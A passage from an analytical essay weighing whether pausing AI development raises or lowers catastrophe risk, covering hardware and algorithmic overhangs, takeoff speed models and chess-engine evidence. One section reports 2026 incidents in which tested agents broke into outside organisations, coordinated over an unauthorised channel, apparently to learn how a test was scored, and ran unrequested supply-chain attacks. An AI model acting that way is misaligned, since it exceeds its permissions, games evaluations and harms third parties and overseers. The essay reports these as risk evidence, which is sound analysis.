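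But a speed above zero can still be very slow. If the step hazard in the invented example rises with the square of speed (*z* = 2), an 18-month takeoff still has a total step hazard of 0.20, but a takeoff of *T* months now has 3.6/*T*. With a state hazard of 0.01 a month, *H* is 0.01*T* + 3.6/*T*, which is lowest at about 19 months. With a state hazard of 0.001 a month, the safest takeoff lasts 60 months and has an 11.3 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 19.6 percent for an 18-month takeoff. So 2PM goes too far in telling executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Whether waiting helps depends on the size of the state hazard and on *z*, and nobody has measured either for AI.

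Good regulation can make speed safer even when *z* is somewhat above 1. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner get this result partly because one safety measure can cover several dangerous experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, unlike safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. They say their model overstates the effect. Much AI safety work looks more like the laboratory equipment, since developers have to test each new model separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose the best policy, and admit that severe and lasting policy failures could reverse the conclusion.

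### Whether today's AI would stay dangerous

Readers of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an earlier draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019, disagreed about how much danger would remain if progress stopped. One objected that the hazard might fall close to zero if growth stopped. Another guessed that most of the present hazard came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and only a little from current research. If existing dangers account for 80 percent of a hazard of 1 percent a century, stopping research lowers it only to 0.8 percent.

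For AI, some of the best evidence comes from what agents did without permission in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended.

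Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

A ban on training stronger models would leave these models in existence and still able to break into computer systems. These incidents make it hard to maintain that the state hazard of present AI is exactly zero. But nobody died, people regained control, and there is no obvious way to estimate the monthly chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from such break-ins. They are consistent with a hazard of 0.001 a month and with one a hundred times lower.

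The incidents also happened during tests. Some testing would continue under a freeze, but a developer that isn't producing new models has fewer unfamiliar systems to test, so part of this danger is step risk. A freeze would also give developers time to repair the faults in their test environments before a stronger model found new ones. But companies might run many more copies of the same models or give them access to more important systems, which could raise the hazard even if capability stayed the same.

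It also matters how capable the models are when the freeze happens. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Two models in a simulation don't establish a trend, but the difference is consistent with Gan's assumption that stronger models are more dangerous to keep in use.

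### Dangers that advanced AI might end

Delay could also be dangerous because it prolongs exposure to catastrophes that an advanced AI would have prevented. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, the same from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural dangers together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. A 2022 forum essay used his estimates to compare the danger of building superintelligence with the danger of waiting for it. It put the total risk from natural dangers, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics at about 0.003 percent a year. At that rate, a fifteen-year delay adds less than 0.05 percentage points of risk.

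Future technologies other than AI look much more dangerous. Ord gave engineered pandemics about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The essay put the total risk from engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has identified yet at about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. If that risk were spread evenly over the century, it would come to about 1.3 percentage points in fifteen years, including about 0.5 from engineered pandemics. The risk probably isn't spread evenly, since the tools for designing a pathogen are likely to get better and cheaper.

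The essay treated these technologies mainly as step risks, so the order in which they arrive matters. If superintelligence comes first and is safe, it might help people get through the arrival of advanced biotechnology. If it comes last, people have to get through the other dangers without that help and then face AI. But once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, the danger continues every month and becomes a state risk too.

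According to the essay, a war between great powers is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe directly, but it could ruin the cooperation needed to develop AI safely. A longer wait leaves more time for such a war to happen before advanced AI is developed, but also more time for relations to improve, so the risk of war doesn't clearly count against delay.

All of this assumes that advanced AI would end the other dangers. The essay's author thought it would, more or less by definition, because an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to remove them and would not be a danger itself. One reader objected that the essay had simply assumed this. Another thought governments might go to war against an AI whose aims conflicted with their own, and that this would be especially dangerous if the AI were only moderately more capable than people. AI might also make pathogens easier to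 design before it makes them easier to stop.

The possible benefit of AI arriving earlier therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that the AI is safe, strong enough and put to this use. If that chance is one half, avoiding a fifteen-year delay reduces the risk by about 0.7 percentage points on the even-spread figures. For someone who thinks engineered pandemics alone carry a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, the reduction is about 7 points, which might justify taking some extra risk with AI.

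## Computing power that accumulates during a delay

If AI is developed later, more computing power will probably be available when it arrives. Writers on AI risk call the resulting danger a hardware overhang, but they use the term for two different situations.

### Running copies and training models

The older meaning concerns the moment when somebody first finds the software for human-level AI. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagine that chips keep improving for years while the right algorithms prove "fiendishly difficult" to work out. Once they are found, the AI can spread across a huge stock of cheap chips. There could soon be more AIs than people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. *Hardware overhang*, a short definition by the research group AI Impacts, also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before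 the chips are cheap and the first powerful AI costs so much to run that it stays rare.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that a project might grow by several factors of ten just by buying more hardware. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of that chapter for an online reading group, one reader doubted that a project could reach human level while cheap, useful hardware was still available to buy. Another suggested that this could happen if the right algorithm were so unlike earlier ones that extra chips were no use until someone found it, but conceded that one would then have to explain why the algorithm starts working so abruptly.

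The doubt applies well to today's developers, who already train on enormous numbers of chips. But training a model takes far more chips than running it. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about 8. On those figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies once training ended. The commenter added that a model three times the size takes nine times the computing power to train but only three times as much to run, so its training chips could run 3,750 copies. Some overhang of this kind therefore exists however soon AI arrives, and a delay makes it larger if chips become cheaper and more numerous.

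The newer meaning is about training. AI Impacts uses "overhang" for any situation in which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission, especially through larger training runs. The chips can already be in use answering customers' questions, as long as a company could switch them to training once a restriction ended.

### What happens when a restriction ends

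Suppose a government caps training runs for a year but leaves chip factories alone. Companies keep buying chips and use the extra ones to serve customers. When the cap ends, they switch many of those chips to training. They have no more computing power than they would have had without the cap, but their best model is a year behind, so they pass through the next levels of capability faster than they otherwise would have.

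In Gan's model of takeoff, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, about as fast as the computing power for training has grown since the early 2010s. After a one-year pause, the developer restarts with four times the computing power it had when it stopped. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power (an elasticity of one half), so research is then twice as fast as before the pause.

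The last two columns of this table apply Gan's formulas to a pause at the very start of an 18-month takeoff.

| Length of pause | Computing power at restart | Research speed at restart | Length of takeoff after restart | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 year | 4 times | 2 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
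| 2 years | 16 times | 4 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 64 times | 8 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, because the developer makes up nearly seven months afterward. A three-year pause shortens takeoff to less than four months. If safety researchers do their best work during takeoff, the three-year pause would take away four fifths of that time and give them three years with the weakest models instead.

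One forum commenter arrived at a much higher figure for a three-year pause, about 32,000. The commenter assumed three new generations of chips, each providing four times as much computing power per dollar, for a factor of 64. Better methods would contribute another factor of 64, and companies' willingness to spend would double each year, for a further factor of 8. The total looks too high, because the historical trend of doubling every six months gives a factor of only 64 over three years, and that trend includes rising spending as well as better chips.

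A developer could also use the extra chips for safety research. In Gan's model, a developer that restarts after a year needs only 12.5 percent of its computing power, instead of 50 percent, to follow its original schedule exactly, and it can give most of the rest to that research. The accumulated chips might then make takeoff safer, but somebody would have to stop the developer from using them to catch up.

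### Would developers catch up?

AI Impacts describes two extreme models of what follows a pause. In one, a developer that stops can return to the underlying curve of AI progress as soon as it resumes. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a developer that stops for a year stays a year behind. With a one-year pause at the start, Gan's 18-month takeoff could still end around month 18 in the first model and would end at month 30 in the second. Under Gan's assumptions, it would end at month 23.

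AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the extremes but doesn't know where. It would help to know how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, computing power was the main obstacle, and developers who suddenly had more of it could catch up quickly. If it would have been far weaker, they would first have to do the years of work on methods and data that a pause had interrupted.

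Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause, because they learn from each training run how to do a larger one. AI Impacts gives the example of a run with 10^28 operations, roughly 500 times what GPT-4 took, which would go better if the developer had done one a tenth of that size a year earlier. A pause also interrupts the feedback from better systems, which speed up research, earn money, attract investors and researchers, and generate useful data. Frightening new capabilities could instead turn people against AI, but AI Impacts expects these feedback effects to speed up progress on balance.

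What a company loses by pausing alone also depends on whether it can catch up afterward. If it can catch up fully, it regains its lead, and if it can't, it permanently loses part of it. So a pause can't both waste the company's entire lead and cause a full-sized leap when it ends.

A cap on training causes a leap only if developers also get free of it suddenly, either because they evade it or because the government drops it. According to AI Impacts, the policy could expire, a court could strike it down, or the government could panic about progress in a rival country. Panic seems especially dangerous, since the government would lift the cap just when it was most in a hurry. If the cap lasts and nobody can evade it, the extra chips don't matter for training. A government could also raise the cap gradually, or allow larger training runs when they pass safety tests. Some ways of slowing AI, such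 as making computing power more expensive, don't build up a stock of chips.

A forum commenter in 2023, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, guessed that if AI already looked a year more advanced, advanced AI would arrive only about half a year sooner. Progress also depends on rising investment, better chips, newly trained researchers and finished products. Impressive AI speeds these up, but by less than a year, because each takes time. If this also works in reverse, a year of delay now would postpone advanced AI by about half a year, and developers would make up the rest. That is close to the five months in Gan's scenario, although neither figure is a measurement.

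On this guess, speeding up AI progress by a year loses a year now and gains half a year later, so the two balance out if later time is worth twice as much as present time. The commenter thought later time was significantly more valuable, and that most safety work so far was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to the danger. Even so, the commenter thought faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3 and was probably harmful by 2023, though less so than people assumed. The commenter admitted that this view might look wrong in retrospect if very good safety work turned out to need stronger systems than those of 2023.

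Another participant accepted the half-year idea as a best guess but had some evidence against it. In preliminary, unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies, large advances didn't seem to change the rate of progress afterwards. If so, developers who hurry now won't slow down later, and those who pause may not speed up. But the data set was small, the participant had done no rigorous statistics, and the work looked at trends that weren't slowing down.

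### Old chess programs on new computers

Nobody has paused AI development and then resumed it, and AI Impacts doubts that history offers a great analogue. Chess gives some indirect evidence, because old programs still run. Running an old program on a new computer resembles the situation of a developer that made no progress on methods during a pause but has better chips afterward.

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* offered prizes of up to $10,000 for tests of this kind. It distinguished three reasons why chess programs had improved: better software, bigger computers, and software that made better use of bigger computers.

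hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, had Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, play Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine. Rebel lost 1,893 of the 1,911 games and drew the other 18. From this, hippke calculated that the new hardware had raised Rebel's Elo rating from 2,415 to 2,689. (A player with a 200-point advantage in Elo should score about 76 percent.) Stockfish had a rating of 3,630. So roughly 200 times as much computing power had closed 274 points of a 1,215-point gap, or 23 percent.

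Hardware made a larger contribution over a shorter period. When hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, the eightfold growth in computing power between those years closed about half of the gap in strength. The share falls to 30 percent when the ratings come from games between Stockfish versions, which exaggerate the gap. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times its original computing power to match Stockfish 13. hippke attributes the difference to diminishing returns. Each doubling of computing power added about 63 rating points to Stockfish 3 but only about 36 to Rebel, which went through many more doublings.

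hippke had already run the opposite test in 2019, with a new program on old computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 8 plays as well as Garry Kasparov on a desktop processor from 1994, three years before he lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue. Better software was worth about ten years of better hardware, or between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the program's rating falls only from 3,400 to about 3,000 on the computing power of a 1997 desktop. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did both tests with programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, using software and hardware 20 years apart. Better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

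Twenty-five years of hardware progress gave Rebel less than a quarter of the improvement, which is fairly reassuring about a pause that stops research on methods while chip production continues. The tests of new programs on old machines are less reassuring about a pause that stops only large training runs, since people could still look for better methods.

But chess may be a poor guide to modern AI. New hardware lets Rebel search more positions, but the program stays the same. A developer coming out of a pause could use its existing methods to train a new and larger network, so it would probably gain more from extra chips than Rebel did. One commenter on the prize announcement noted that the strongest programs rely on neural networks that nobody could plausibly have trained on 20-year-old hardware. Another thought chess was unusual because its programs had improved through many small tricks,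 without breakthroughs. The proposer replied to the first commenter that similar returns to research across several fields would still be some evidence about neural networks.

### Objections to the overhang argument

A pause gives people more time, so anyone who opposes one because of an overhang has to show that the overhang would do more harm than the extra time would do good. One forum writer thought people should doubt such claims until they had looked at the details. If advanced AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause gives people more time however much computing power accumulates. This point has become stronger since 2023, as forecasters have come to expect advanced AI sooner.

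The same writer argued that an overhang takes away useful time only if developers use it up in less time than takeoff would have taken anyway. If takeoff would have lasted two years and developers need two years to make use of the accumulated chips, no useful time is lost. In Gan's scenario, takeoff is about seven months shorter after a one-year pause, but the developer can use all of its new computing power on the first day. A real company would have to learn how to train on many more chips at once, so its takeoff would probably shorten by less.

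The writer also doubted that the chips would accumulate at all. Chipmakers expand because AI companies want more chips, so a pause should reduce investment in new factories, better designs and supporting infrastructure. Fewer people might enter the field too. Chips were scarce even during the boom of the time, which the writer took as a sign that manufacturers were cautious about expanding.

Others replied that the shortage might only reflect the time it takes to build factories. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, also sold graphics cards for video games, and companies would want more chips to run the models they already had. Existing commitments would keep research on new hardware going for some years. One commenter estimated that if a pause covered only the largest training runs, about 90 percent of the overhang problem would remain. These replies apply to the AI Futures Project's temporary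 pause, in which all computing power would go to outside customers, so chipmakers would keep a large market. They might expand more slowly, though, without the prospect of a new generation of models to train.

Like Ord, others would stop the chips from accumulating. One commenter preferred a pause on chip factories to a pause on training, because a factory that opens five years late can't make up the lost time the way software can.

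Altman's 2023 argument for using up the available computing power early works if there is a fixed limit on what developers can spend. But, as AI Impacts notes, progress brings in revenue and investment, so a company that hurries also raises the limit. While spending is still rising, faster progress mainly brings advanced AI sooner, and it also pays for more chips. The argument is stronger when companies are close to the most they could ever raise. The commenter behind the half-year estimate would answer that investment responds to progress with a lag, so developers get back only some of the time they gained by hurrying.

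*Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the case for racing ahead entirely. It argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzees to humans was gradual in human terms but much too fast for other animals to adapt to. An AI that at first needed a large part of the world's computing power might therefore soon find algorithms and chip designs that made it possible to run a thousand much faster ones. There is plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. If training takes most of the chips, they become available to run copies of the AI when training ends.

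Thresholds would weaken the case for haste, because using more chips early wouldn't make takeoff gradual. But the size of the chip stock would still matter, because an AI that crosses a threshold can do more with a large stock than with a small one. Waiting makes the stock larger unless somebody restricts production.

The website's other objection is that nobody knows how to make AI care about what its designers want, and that building stronger systems as soon as possible doesn't solve this. It adds that Altman undermined his own argument when he rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI acted on the argument, but it doesn't show whether a pause would end in a jump.

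### A pause that teaches nothing

Most people who worry about overhangs assume that a faster takeoff after a pause would be more dangerous. Gan shows that it could also be safer, because the developer would spend less time operating each dangerous model. In this calculation, nobody learns anything about safety during the pause or afterwards, and computing power keeps growing. The total hazard changes in two ways:

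change in *H* = (state hazard added while waiting) − (state hazard saved after the restart)

The first term is the length of the pause multiplied by the monthly hazard of the model that the developer keeps in use. The second adds up the state hazard at every later level of capability, multiplied by the time the developer saves there. For a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, the share of time saved at a given level is

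1 / (1 + 2^(*t*/12))

where *t* is the month in which the developer would have reached that level without a pause. The share is one half at the start, when research goes twice as fast, and about a quarter at the end of an 18-month takeoff. Step hazard drops out, because Gan assumes that it doesn't depend on speed.

In this scenario, waiting for a year adds 12 × 0.00235, or about 0.028, to the total hazard, but the faster climb afterwards subtracts 0.201. The total hazard therefore falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 percent to just over 70. Compute floors raise the risk in the same circumstances because they add time at every level, whereas a pause at the start adds time only when AI is weakest.

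A later pause is more dangerous because the developer keeps a stronger model in use while it waits, but the reduction in risk afterwards depends little on when the pause starts. The two effects cancel out for a pause that begins in month 12.8 of the 18, and any later pause raises the risk if the developer learns nothing from it. This result also depends on the danger being much greater at the end of takeoff than at the beginning. If state hazard were the same at every level, a pause without learning would always add risk, because takeoff would last longer overall.

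The benefit comes entirely from the accumulated chips. Suppose weaker demand slowed chip production, so that computing power only doubled during the year and then resumed its usual growth. Under the same formulas, the pause would lower the risk by about 1.9 points instead of 4.7. If computing power didn't grow at all during the pause, the risk would rise by about 0.7 points.

Although takeoff ends only about five months late, the developer also gives up more of its lead than that. It reaches the first new level of capability a full year late, and a rival could get there first.

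Gan warns that the result could reverse if danger rises faster than in proportion to speed (a *z* above 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model), which is how many people think of an overhang. If *z* is 2 and the risk without a pause is still 75 percent, the one-year pause at the start raises that risk by about 2.7 percentage points. The pause starts to raise risk at a *z* of about 1.6, where doubling a developer's speed makes each step just over 1.5 times as dangerous.

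## Methods that accumulate, and whether a later takeoff is faster

A developer in Gan's model ends a pause with more chips but the same methods. Real researchers would probably spend the pause looking for better methods, which can also accumulate.

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a model to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less computing power by 2019. Over the same period, chips improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have provided 11 times as much computing power per dollar. The two gains multiply, so training a model to AlexNet's level would have cost about 480 times less.

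An algorithmic overhang is a stock of known methods that nobody has yet applied to the most capable systems. Suppose a government bans large training runs for three years, and each year researchers working on small models cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a tenth. By the end, a developer could match the best model from before the ban with a thousandth of the computing power. If the ban allows runs of that size, developers will keep improving their models, and the ban will gradually stop working. If it doesn't, the methods will go unused until the ban ends, when the first large training run can use them all at once.

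### How fast methods improve

Nobody knows the rate for language models with any precision. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assume that a model's capability (*C*) depends on the computing power used to train it (*F*) and the quality of its methods (*b*):

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

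Comparing models of different sizes that had the same training recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the estimate of *k* comes from only twelve models in three families. One family gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

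*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) takes a more direct approach. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least computing power so far. The median line implies that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. The author's overall guess is 20, with an 80 percent chance of it being between 2 and 200.

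Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI's review of these estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's capability with 3 percent of the computing power. Distillation greatly helps weaker actors who want to copy the best existing models, but it helps much less in going beyond them, so MIRI's higher figures probably overstate the jump that would follow a pause.

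The lines are also noisy, with slopes from about 2 to 30,000 a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models were producing the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44 instead of 60, with the median still at 16. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because newer models do more of their computing while answering, which the measure leaves out. Even so, their forecasts for the year to September 2026 ended up similar, a factor of 20 from the author and about 13 from the critic.

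Epoch AI's reviewer guesses 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, but admits that the guess might be different on another day.

| Estimate | Factor per year | Factor after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate for 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 27 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 216 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1,000 |
| MIRI's overall guess | 20 | 8,000 |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60 | 216,000 |

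In Gan's scenario, computing power grows 64-fold in three years. Better methods would multiply the effect of that growth by less than 64 at the older estimate, and by 1,000 at Epoch AI's best guess, for a combined gain equivalent to 64,000 times the original computing power. But all of these rates come from years in which developers were free to train ever larger models.

### What researchers can find without large experiments

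Much of the measured progress may depend on those larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the period's main innovations on small models, and these accounted for a factor of less than 10. Innovations they didn't test probably contributed another factor of less than 10, so both groups probably explain a combined factor of less than 100.

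They attribute most of the rest to methods that help more as training runs grow. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less computing power than the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending this trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but that is about 100,000 times beyond the largest experiment.

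Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses these results to estimate how much efficiency would have risen if training runs had stayed small. With the actual growth in computing power, efficiency rose by an estimated factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10^18 operations, it would have risen by a factor of 155, nearly all of it from the switch to transformers. Over three years, these rates give factors of about 42 and about 7, respectively.

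If that is right, a cap on training runs would stay effective for longer than people have assumed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the older estimate of a factor of 3 a year and concludes that inspectors must either monitor a lot of computing power from the start or keep extending their coverage. If small models improve more slowly, inspectors could extend their coverage more slowly. The result also gives some support to the view of the commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan that 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.

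But a method that looks minor during a pause could matter much more afterwards. Forethought gives the example of a method that would save a factor of 3 if someone found it today, but a factor of 100 if they found it later and used it in a much larger training run. Slow progress on small models therefore doesn't rule out a large jump, especially if chips have accumulated. Other methods, such as filtering the training data, seem to help small models but hurt very large ones. After a pause, developers would have to find out which of their new methods still worked on large models, which would delay the jump somewhat.

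Forethought also doubts that governments could hold back methods while letting training runs grow, as Plan A proposes. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice.

Epoch AI's reviewer thinks better training data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do, and points out that leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. Companies can prepare data without training a large model. The AI Futures Project's temporary pause would let them generate data for later training runs, so at least this part of the stock could keep growing.

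### Why stopping one kind of progress can leave more of another

Maxime Riché, in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, considers what happens when some kinds of progress stop and others continue. In the model, capability is the sum of three terms:

log(investment) + log(computing power per dollar) + log(capability per unit of computing power)

Riché treats investment, hardware and software as three pools of possible improvement. The software pool includes improvements that nobody has discovered yet, so it is much larger than a stock of known methods. Takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level, so using less of one pool before takeoff means using more of another. The speed of takeoff depends on how much is left in each pool and how fast AI can use it up.

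Some pools can be used up faster than others. A company that wants to spend much more on training may have to wait 15 months for a new supercomputer. Software improvements are quicker to make, and Riché thinks they are also the largest pool.

An invented example shows the effect of a pause in software research. Each pool of possible improvements is measured in factors of ten, so a pool of 4 can raise capability as much as a 10,000-fold increase in computing power would. Takeoff starts when the pools have contributed a total of 10. At the initial rate, AI would then use up the software pool in one year and the others in two.

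| | Investment | Hardware | Software | Initial speed of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pools | 4 | 6 | 10 | |
| Left at takeoff without a pause | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7.5 a year |
| Left at takeoff after a pause in software research | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8.5 a year |

The total left is the same in both cases, but after the pause more of it is in the pool that AI can use up fastest.

More spending on training also means more AI researchers once training ends. In Riché's model, 10,000 times as much investment lets the developer run 100 times as many copies of the AI afterwards. Since the copies duplicate some of each other's work, they improve software only 10 times as fast. If developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. Without the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. Riché says these numbers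 illustrate the direction of the effects and aren't predictions.

Altman's plan also does badly in this model. If companies bring AI forward by spending more, they reach takeoff with more copies and more software improvements left to make. Faster software research would make takeoff slower, and Riché tentatively suggests that open-source developers could help, because they can't afford the largest training runs and so concentrate on efficiency. By the same logic, a cap on training runs that leaves research free could make takeoff slower, as long as it held, because developers would have to reach human-level AI mainly through better methods, and fewer quick improvements would remain. If the cap ended suddenly, the unused chips would push toward a faster takeoff.

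Riché spent 33 hours on the post and warns that it could be wrong in important ways. One commenter pointed out that the investment pool isn't fixed, because worldwide spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. The amount companies leave unspent now therefore grows, so the model underestimates the benefit of spending early.

### One missing idea

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects a much bigger jump. He doesn't think language models will ever found and run a large company without human help, and he expects somebody to discover a different, far more efficient design.

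Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Nobody knows how they work, but humans developed farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes guesses that AI of this kind could reach human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, including its training, with a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. Once it did anything impressive, it might need no more than 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He thinks this would take at most two years and could happen within a single training run.

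By then, the world would have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these AIs. Muehlhauser and Bostrom described this situation in 2014.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Byrnes collects estimates that language models become three to four times as efficient each year and questions what those estimates measure. He thinks such gains depend on how much data and computing power language models use, so he doesn't expect a brain-like design to need a similarly long series of improvements.

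One objection is that somebody would have found such a profitable design already. Byrnes answers that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has gone unsolved for a long time despite a million-dollar prize. One of his readers calculated that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each, far more than a gaming card can hold. Another questioned whether a radically new design would run well on existing chips. If it didn't, much of the accumulated hardware would be useless for it.

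A third reader argued that falling computing costs could bring the discovery sooner. Roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later, so many more people could afford to experiment. On this view, cheaper chips make the idea both easier to find and more dangerous once someone finds it.

Byrnes would still prefer AI to arrive later, because he thinks alignment research needs much more time. He expects a sudden takeoff whenever researchers find the new design, and waiting would only give the AI more chips. He also doubts that campaigns against language models will slow the people most likely to find that design, who work on small experimental models and publish their results.

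If language models can automate AI research in 2027, as many forecasters now expect, they may produce superintelligence before anyone finds Byrnes's design, or they may find that design themselves. His scenario is most relevant if progress in language models stalls, or if governments restrict them but not other research.

### Whether late AI would improve more slowly

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy presented an economic model of takeoff. He measured progress in effective computing power, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In the model, impressive AI attracts investment, and AI that can do research then speeds up work on chips and software. Davidson's central guess was that AI able to do every job would need about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as AI able to do 20 percent of them. He expected that increase to take about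 three years, around 2040, and superintelligence to follow within another year.

If that distance is larger, human-level AI arrives later and takeoff lasts longer. But takeoff can still be fast when the problem is harder. In one of Davidson's examples, 20,000 human researchers double the efficiency of software in two years. He assumes that a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AI can do the work. The first doubling by AI researchers still takes only about a month, because the computers used for training can run 100 million of them.

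Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its authors call a rough research note, gives two reasons for Cotra's view that longer timelines go with slower takeoffs. The first is that technical difficulty slows AI progress both before and after human level. The second concerns three ways AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software is the quickest to improve, and developers will probably automate that work first. If better software alone can cause a takeoff, it is likely to come early and be fast. If AI is still well short of superintelligence years after automating software research, further progress probably has to wait for new chips and factories.

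Whether better software is enough depends on what economists call the returns to research, *r*. Each doubling of the total work ever done on software multiplies its efficiency by 2^*r*. AI that improves its own software can keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips if *r* is above 1, but progress fades if *r* is below 1. Existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's reviewer notes that many of them assume methods improve threefold a year, so *r* would be higher if the true figure were tenfold. But *r* should be lower if much of the past improvement came from larger training runs. The reviewer leans towards thinking that a shortage of computing power would limit AI progress, but still sees about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year.

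Forethought's argument applies when the delay is not forced. In that case, AI arriving late suggests that *r* is low, unless it is late only because the one idea Byrnes describes is still missing.

An imposed delay provides much less evidence about *r*. If a government stops companies from using AI for AI research until 2040, nobody will find out before then whether software improvements alone can cause a takeoff. If they can, they will still be able to in 2040, when more chips will be available.

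Under the AI Futures Project's rule, companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Regulators might learn more from this rule than from a complete halt, because they could watch how much each generation of models speeds up the research. They could tighten the rule if *r* appeared to be above 1.

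## More actors able to build dangerous systems

Better methods and cheaper chips also let more people build AI of a given capability. If only a few companies can afford to train a system at first, a small state may be able to train one like it a few years later, and a criminal group some years after that. The later advanced AI arrives, the further this proliferation may have gone.

### How the price of entry falls

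The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability is

cost = computing power needed × price of computing power

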